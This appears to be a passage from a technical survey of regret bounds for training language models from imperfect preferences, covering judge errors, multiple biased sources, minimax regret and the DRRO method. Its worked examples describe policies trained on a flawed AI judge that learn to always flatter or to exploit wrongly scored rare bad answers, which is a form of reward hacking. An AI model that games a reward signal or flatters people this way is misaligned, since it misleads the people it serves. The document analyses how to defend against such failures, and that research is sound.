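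External regret is easier to estimate if developers keep every checkpoint. They can take any fixed policy, average its win rate against all the policies used in training, and subtract one half. Suppose the final model beats the starting policies of its three training rounds 80%, 65% and 55% of the time. Its average win rate is 67%, so the regret per round is at least 0.17.

A short run that greatly improves the model must therefore have high regret, because the final policy would have easily beaten the early ones. Average regret can become low only after many more rounds in which no fixed policy has much of an advantage. Three successful rounds of INPO or SPPO show that the updates are useful, but they are too few to show the low regret from which the methods were derived.

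## Can regret protect against errors in the preference signal?

Every regret bound so far measures a policy against the preferences used to train it. If those preferences are wrong, a policy can have no regret and still behave in ways that people would reject. Suppose people prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one 70% of the time, but the AI judge used in training prefers the flattering one 90% of the time. Self-play with this judge produces a policy that always flatters. Its regret is zero under the judge's preferences but 0.2 per round under people's preferences, because the accurate answer would have won 70% of the rounds instead of half.

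A simple comparison of the judge's preferences with people's would reveal an error this large. Errors on rare responses are harder to notice, and training can make those responses common.

### A judge that is almost always right

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a judge's average error is tiny but training on its scores makes the policy much worse. The reference policy nearly always gives a good answer, whose true reward is 0. With probability ε it gives one of K bad answers, whose true reward is −1. The judge scores the good answer correctly but gives every bad answer a score of γ > 0.

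On samples from the reference policy, the judge's mean squared error is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, this is only 0.004, and the judge misranks about 0.2% of random pairs. But the best penalised policy for these scores multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(γ/β), so it gives bad answers 0.3% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the score used in training, and measure regret as the shortfall from the best penalised policy. Then

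regret ≤ C · Var(r − r̂) / (2β).

The variance is taken over the responses that developers check against the truth. C measures how badly those checks cover the policies that training could produce. It is the largest ratio of the probability that such a policy gives a response to the probability that the response appears in the checks. In the example with β = 0.1, training makes bad answers 957 times as likely, so C is 957 and the bound is about 19. The bound is loose, since the actual regret is about 1.6, but it shows why a small average error guarantees little when C is large.

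*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for neural reward models. A weaker penalty lets the policy earn more reward but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only some values of β are safe.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that wrong rewards for improbable responses have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training. This seems to contradict the result of Dandapanthula and colleagues, but the two results assume different lengths of training. A policy gradient pushes a response up in proportion to its current probability, so a response that appears once in 1,000 samples gets very little push at first. The proof by Shang and colleagues covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer that is, the rarer the response must be for the effect to stay negligible.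 Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Stopping early can therefore protect against wrong rewards for rare responses, but it also keeps the policy from finding rare good answers.

Some errors even help. Shang and colleagues show that training can stall on a common but mediocre answer, and that scoring this answer too low can speed up progress towards a better one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still make progress arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. The share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly therefore does not reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be.

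One remedy is to check the responses that training might make common. For each response, Dandapanthula and colleagues find the highest probability that any policy trained on a plausible reward would give it, then sample responses in proportion to that probability. Suppose there are 100 bad answers, with the other numbers as before and β = 0.1. After 71,000 checks on samples from the reference policy, there is still a 95% chance that the retrained policy would give bad answers at least 73% of the time. With samples drawn by the new method, about 1,500 checks are enough to make bad answers very rare.

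The advantage is so large partly because each check in this model corrects only one answer's score, whereas a real judge could generalise from a few corrections. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with the new samples reduced the problem, but ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually can't verify.

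Another remedy is to keep updating the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy produces, and retrains the reward model on them. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but reweighting can't supply information about responses that are missing from the data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward with new comparisons, and proves a regret bound of order √T. Its tests start from rewards whose best policies ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles by true return, and assume that the new comparisons follow the true reward.

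### Several imperfect judges

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, drop that assumption. In each of T rounds, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. The sources could be people, reward models or automated tests. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour with probability p*_t, but source m prefers it with probability p^m_t. The total deviation of each source must stay within a budget ω:

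Σ |p^m_t − p*_t| ≤ ω, with the sum running over all T rounds.

Regret uses the ideal judge's probabilities, which the learner never sees. It is the total shortfall in how often the learner's policies would beat the reference policy, compared with the best policy. If the learner knows how its environment works, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order

√(T/M) + ω,

ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the reward. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order than the larger of these two terms.

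Adding sources shrinks the first term, which comes from chance in individual verdicts, but not the second, which comes from bias. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the terms are equal when ω = 50, an average deviation of half a percentage point per round. If every source is off by five percentage points in every round, ω is 500 and extra sources barely help. If the bias never fades, ω grows in proportion to T, and the regret per round need not go to zero.

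The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two actions. One beats the reference policy with probability ½ + ω/T and the other with probability ½, but every source answers by flipping a fair coin. The learner can't tell which action is better, so on average it chooses the worse one in half the rounds. With T = 10,000 and ω = 500, the better action's advantage is five percentage points and the expected regret is 250. The expected regret is the same with four sources or a thousand, because none of their answers reflect the difference between the actions.

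Treating biased verdicts as unbiased can make regret much worse. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a standard algorithm that simply pools all the verdicts has regret of order ω√T. With ω = 50 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is 5,000 instead of about 100, ignoring constants. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward models still differ widely, because a biased verdict there could distort the estimate most.

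The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee fails if the true value is higher. When the environment is unknown, there is also a term of order √T that extra judges don't reduce, since they all watch the same behaviour. The theory treats every departure from the ideal judge as an error, even when people want different things.

### Choosing a policy before the reward is known

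Minimax regret limits a policy's shortfall under every reward function still thought possible, so it doesn't rely on a single estimate of the reward.

| Policy | Earned under reward 1 | Earned under reward 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| b | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Maximising the lowest value selects c, which gives up 6 points under reward 1 to gain at most 1 over b under reward 2. Minimising the largest regret selects b. Randomly choosing a 20% of the time and b 80% of the time does slightly better, with an expected regret of 1.6 under both rewards.

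Minimax regret doesn't need a probability for each reward function. If the developer had these probabilities, maximising expected reward would also select b when reward 1 has a probability between 20% and 60%. Above 60%, it would select a, and minimax regret would give a lower expected reward because it would still select b.

Regan and Boutilier also use minimax regret to decide what to ask next. Their method starts with a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each action in each state. Each question is whether one of these rewards is above the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the range. A simple strategy is to ask about the widest range. Their preferred strategy is to multiply each range's width by how often the action occurs, either under the current minimax-regret policy or under the rival policy that produces its largest regret, and ask about the range with the highest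 score. A range of 10 for an action that occurs 0.1 times on average scores 1, while a range of 4 for an action that occurs twice scores 8. The next question is therefore about the second action, since learning more about the first would hardly affect the decision.

On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The reward ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range left only 16% of that width but reduced regret more slowly. In a simulated computing centre with 900 combinations of state and action, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations.

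The answers in these tests were always correct. A single wrong answer could remove the true reward from the set, in which case the guarantee would no longer apply. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

Minimax regret can also help when a correct reward is informative only in rare situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 1% of the maximum average reward, so ordinary training may not correct it. A trainer that looks for the mazes with the most regret will move the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mix of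 the mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust, though it sometimes still produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes, so it does not protect against a judge who is wrong about those mazes.

### Regret-robust training for language models

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to a learned reward model. Their method, DRRO, considers all reward functions s close to the fitted reward r̂. For each prompt it solves

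min over π of max over s of [ max over π' of V_s(π') − V_s(π) ], subject to Σ |s(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ δ.

V_s(π) is the average reward of π under s, the sum runs over all responses, and δ is the total error the method allows for. "Wasserstein" refers to a distance between probability distributions. The original problem allows for a distribution over reward functions, but only its average affects the result, so the condition can be written more simply in terms of s.

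The worst case has a simple form. An adversary spends the whole budget on raising the reward of a single response y. A rival that always gives y then earns r̂(y) + δ, while π gains only δπ(y). The largest regret is therefore

δ + max over y of [ r̂(y) − δπ(y) ] − Σ π(y) r̂(y).

To keep worst-case regret small, the policy must give some probability to every response that might have ranked first without a modest error in the preference signal. The more common approach maximises worst-case value instead. There, an adversary lowers the reward of whichever response the policy gives most often, so the policy spreads its probability across several responses.

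Here are the solutions for three responses with fitted rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Error budget δ | Minimising worst-case regret | Maximising worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 30%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 53%, 43%, 3% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

With the largest budget, maximising worst-case value produces the lowest-scoring answer a third of the time. DRRO produces it 3% of the time, because an adversary would need half the budget just to make that answer as good as the best one.

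Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted rewards rank all responses correctly, DRRO earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top-ranked response would do at least as well as either method. The theorem therefore compares how much true reward the two methods give up for protection they don't need, and doesn't show which protects better when the ranking is wrong.

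Listing every possible response is impossible, so the practical algorithm samples 16 per prompt and adds a bonus to their rewards that is larger for responses with high scores and low probabilities. The error budget grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, where the reward model is less reliable. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and evaluated it with a larger reward model. The table shows each method's best improvement as measured by the evaluator, and the improvement measured by the training reward model at the same point. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

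| Method | Evaluator | Training reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| DRRO, bonus shared and budget growing | 1.43 | 2.53 |

DRRO did best, but only with both practical changes. The version that gives the whole bonus to one response, following the exact solution, did worse than PPO and GRPO. The results therefore support the complete algorithm more than minimax regret on its own. The scores also come from each method's best point in training, and a developer without the evaluator wouldn't know when to stop.

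The evaluator was automated and not fully independent of training, because it had labelled the 20,000 pairs used to improve the training reward model, and Wang and colleagues also used it to choose settings. The training reward model agreed with the evaluator on 85.7% of test pairs. When they used a reward model that agreed on 95.2%, the methods performed about equally well, as one would expect when there is little error to protect against.

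### What the guarantee depends on

Minimax regret gives no guarantee if the true reward is outside the set. In the example with policies a, b and c, suppose the true reward is a third one, under which they earn 5, 0 and 5. Policy b then has a regret of 5, although its largest regret over the set is 2. Making the set larger reduces this risk but also makes the policy depend less on the data, and with a large enough budget DRRO chooses almost at random.

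Adding a policy can also change which of the existing policies the rule selects. Suppose a new policy d earns 1 under reward 1 and 10 under reward 2. The largest regrets of a, b and c rise to 10, 7 and 6, and the largest regret of d is 9, so the rule now selects c instead of b. Regret compares a policy with the best alternative, but some developers may care more about not making a model worse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses that aim with a worst-case-value method. For a given correlation between the proxy and true rewards, the method maximises a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy.

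Regan and Boutilier's exact method was feasible only for small problems, because it repeatedly searches for the reward and rival policy that cause the most regret. An approximation took under three seconds per question in the computing-centre test, which had 90 states. Computing minimax regret is NP-hard in general, but DRRO avoids most of the computation by solving each prompt separately. That solution is exact only if the policy can change its answer to one prompt without affecting the others, which a neural network cannot do.

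Errors that all annotators share are the hardest to deal with. Averaging over more annotators leaves a common bias unchanged, as the coin-flip example shows, and comparing reward models doesn't reveal it if they all learned from the same biased labels. DRRO could in principle allow for the bias, but the budget would have to cover every affected response. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses with fitted rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and annotators have overrated half of them by one point each. The budget would have to be 500, and DRRO would then give the top response a probability of only 0.2%, twice what it would get under a uniform choice. Developers would do better to look for evidence that doesn't share the bias, such as a specialist's check or a measured outcome.
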